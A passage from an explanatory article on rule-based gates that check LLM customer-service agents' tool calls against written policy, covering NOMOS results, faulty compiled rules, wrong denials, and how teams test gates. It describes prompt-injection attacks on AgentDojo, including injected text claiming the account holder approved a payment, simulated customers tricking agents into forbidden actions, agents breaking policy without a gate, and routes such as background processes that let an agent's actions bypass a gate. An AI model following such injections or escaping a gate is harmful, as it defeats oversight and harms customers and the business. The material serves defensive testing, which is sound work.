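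4. Code keeps the rules that most of the five attempts agree on and stores each one with its original clause.

People have to list the conditions and write the code that evaluates each one. The list for the three customer-service domains has 34 conditions. One is that a reservation is in basic economy, so the sentence about basic economy becomes a rule that blocks the flight-change tool whenever that condition is true.

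#### Faults in the proposed rules

The third step was essential. The retail policy requires the agent to authenticate customers at the start of a conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two tools that do the authenticating, so no conversation could have got past authentication. Other rules required the customer's confirmation before the agent could look up a flight, or checked an argument that the tool doesn't have.

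*NOMOS* reports that code repaired or rejected 37% of the proposed airline rules and 13% of the retail rules for faults like these. After the code merged duplicates, 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules remained. In a separate trial with all these checks switched off, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could never have worked.

A rule can also run without errors but misstate the policy. To catch such rules, NOMOS replays them over recorded conversations in which the agent had no gate. It flags a rule that would have blocked at least 90% of a tool's calls in successful conversations. In telecom, the policy tells agents to check that a bill is overdue before they request payment. The compiled rule instead banned payment requests for overdue bills, and in the replay it blocked 47 of 49 requests that looked legitimate.

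The basic economy rule passed both tests despite being wrong. The airline's policy lets a passenger change cabin on the same flights, but the rule also blocked that, and a review of a sample of refusals found four that were wrong for this reason. Corners had also written a reference set of rules by hand, but it contained the same mistake, so comparing the two sets showed no problem. The errors were discovered only after a different model judged the refusals and the developers checked its objections against the transcripts.

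#### Results and missing rules

Corners used the hand-written reference rules to count violations, so that NOMOS wasn't used to evaluate itself. The agent ran on a fairly small open model, Gemma 4 26B.

| | Airline, no gate | Airline, NOMOS | Retail, no gate | Retail, NOMOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes that broke a rule | 66.3% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| Changes made | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
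| Tasks completed | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |

Both differences in tasks completed could be due to chance. But the agent became more consistent on airline tasks, where the probability of succeeding in all three attempts rose from 23% to 37%, with an interval for the gain of 2.6 to 25.4 percentage points.

The violation rates depend on how one reads the policy. Most violations were changes made without the customer's confirmation, and the reference rules require a separate "yes" for every change. If one "yes" can cover several announced changes, the rates without a gate fall to 36.8% for airline and 13.6% for retail, and NOMOS still reduces them to 2.6% and 5.3%.

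About half the remaining retail violations came from two clauses that NOMOS never turned into rules. One of them limits where a refund can go, which for the shop would be the rule that stops $4,900 from going to a new card. NOMOS blocks only what a rule forbids, so when a rule is missing, the call runs without an error. It proposed rules from 6 of the 8 sections of the airline policy and 8 of the 12 sections of the retail policy. It also has no control over what the agent tells the customer.

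#### NOMOS and a model-based verifier

Corners built its own version of the PolicyGuard verifier and ran it on the same airline tasks. The average simulation took 37.1 seconds with the verifier, 74% longer than the 21.3 seconds with NOMOS. The verifier made 347 model calls over 250 conversations, while NOMOS made none and took about 3 microseconds per decision. The agent completed 47.2% of tasks with the verifier and 47.6% with NOMOS.

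When Corners replaced the verifier's model with one it could run locally, the chance of succeeding on all five attempts was 16%, compared with 32% for NOMOS. The original PolicyGuard might do better than a competitor's copy, and outsiders can't easily repeat the comparison because Corners hasn't released NOMOS's code. The difference in running cost is easier to believe because it follows from the design.

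#### NOMOS against prompt injection

*NOMOS* also reports tests on AgentDojo, for which Corners had to write the policies itself. In banking, the attack success rate fell from 46.5% to zero, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 79.2% to 70.8%. However, in 8 of 288 attacked runs, the agent made an injected payment to someone already in the account's history, which the policy allowed.

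In the workplace chat tasks, the attack success rate also fell from 70.5% to zero, but the agent completed only 14.3% of ordinary tasks, compared with 90.5% without the gate. The rules let the agent write only to people, channels and links that the user had named, but much of the work in a chat system involves names and links that the agent finds by reading. A company with that kind of agent would probably switch this gate off.

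### How far these results carry over

Benchmarks have tidy rules and a fixed set of tools. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) reports no wrong refusals in 1,000 simulated trials of a gate for robots. It attributes this to the simulation's clear line between permitted and forbidden actions, and expects wrong refusals in real use. Ravindran and Deochake designed their 20 scenarios together with the rules, which handled all 20 correctly. By contrast, *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites formal monitors that caught most attacks but also raised an alarm in 29.3% of harmless runs.

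Rules can also fail when the tools change. Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Owner-Harm*, tested a gate that combines 46 fixed rules with a model. It caught all 176 harmful requests in a benchmark about crimes such as writing malware. On AgentDojo, the rules alone stopped 1 of 27 injected tasks, and adding the model raised that to 4. The rules targeted threats such as dangerous shell commands, while the AgentDojo attacks used ordinary tools for sending money and email.

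Few tests include an attacker who adapts to the defense. Toyoda, Leung and U (2026), in *guardscope*, count only one published adaptive test of a policy-based monitor, in which Progent held up against a single attack template. Corners reports its own adaptive test in banking, where the injected text claimed that the account holder had approved the payment. No money reached the attacker's account, but the same people designed both the attack and the gate.

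*TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test. Simulated customers, who are not shown the shop's policy, ask for something it forbids, such as a new gift card sent to an outside email address. They give a plausible story and change tactics when the agent resists, for instance by claiming that another employee has already agreed.

Across six models, agents failed in about 39% of these conversations without a gate, 31% with deterministic checks, and 30% with a model-based verifier. These improvements are much smaller than the drop in violations with NOMOS. One reason is that the deterministic checks don't read the conversation and can miss violations that appear only there. Another is that an agent also fails if it resists the trick but doesn't complete the permitted alternative, so the 31% doesn't measure the share of forbidden calls that got past the gate.

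The deterministic checks did better than the verifier on a combined score that also counted success on matching legitimate requests. The score rose for all six models with the checks, but fell slightly for two of them with the verifier. Hashemi Rad and colleagues also found that agents without a gate failed more often, 56% of the time, if the customer first made an unrelated honest request. They didn't report how the gates perform in that situation.

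Language models played all of these customers, and real customers may behave differently. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) measures that difference by having people play the customer in 165 tau-bench tasks. Field data from companies that run gates on live traffic is scarce, so a team has to measure its own error rate.

### How a team can test its own gate

The team can start by listing each clause of the written policy next to the rule that enforces it. Some clauses will have no rule, and for those the team must decide whether to write one, leave the decision to a person or accept the risk. Each rule also needs test calls, and someone other than the rule's author should work out the expected verdicts from the whole policy, not only from the clause behind the rule. For basic economy bookings, the compiled rule and the hand-written one both blocked cabin changes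 that another clause allows.

The team should also check that the gate receives the calls at all. Toyoda and colleagues list 15 routes by which an agent's actions can take effect, such as a background process that keeps running after the tool call ends. Their software performs a fixed set of actions and compares the gate's log with a record kept by the operating system's kernel. Any action that appears only in the kernel's record bypassed the gate. Their trial covered 4 of the 15 routes.

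#### Deliberately broken rules

A set of tests can pass because the rules are right or because the tests are weak. To find out which, the team can break a rule on purpose and rerun the tests. For example, the team could delete the condition in the shop's refund policy that refunds go to the original card. A test that tries to send a refund to a new card should then fail. The team could also change "no more than the amount paid" to "less than the amount paid", and a test that refunds the full $64.00 should fail. If every test still passes after a change, the tests don't check that condition.

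#### A trial that only logs

Next, the team can run the gate on real traffic for a few weeks, recording its verdicts without enforcing them. Harmful calls still run during this trial, so any existing approvals have to stay in place.

The log alone doesn't show which verdicts were right. *POLAR* (2026) makes this point about its own gate, which blocked 1,745 calls in tests. Nobody had independently labelled those calls as harmful or harmless, so the log couldn't show how many blocks were mistakes. Reviewers should therefore judge a sample of calls, including some the gate would have allowed, without seeing its verdicts.

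The sample has to be fairly large. If reviewers check 600 legitimate calls and find no wrong denials, the true rate could still be 0.5%, because at that rate about one such sample in twenty would contain none (0.995⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The trial also can't show whether the agent would correct a call after a real refusal or keep repeating it.

#### Wrong denials and wrong approvals

Suppose a company's agents make 10,000 calls a day, of which 20 are harmful. The gate wrongly denies 0.5% of legitimate calls and catches 90% of harmful ones:

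| | Denied | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate calls (9,980) | about 50 | about 9,930 |
| Harmful calls (20) | 18 | 2 |

Even an error rate of 0.5% means 50 legitimate calls blocked every day, and nearly three-quarters of all denials are mistakes. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens after a call is blocked. If a blocked refund goes to a person who approves it within the hour, the mistake takes up some staff time. If the customer is simply refused, the company wrongly turns away up to 50 people a day.

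The two wrong approvals may cost more and are much harder to find. A random sample of 100 allowed calls has about a 2% chance of including one. The company will learn more by sending known bad calls through a test copy of the system and by checking results afterwards, such as comparing each day's refunds with the orders.

Lowering one of the two error rates also tends to raise the other. If the shop denied every refund above $20, it would stop more fraud but also refuse most honest customers. A team that reports only blocked attacks will tend to tighten the rules until people start working around the gate.

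These figures can change with the model, the tools or the policy, so a team has to measure again whenever it changes any of them. Reddy and colleagues chose their four checks using the cheap model, and some of those checks did harm with GPT-5.2.
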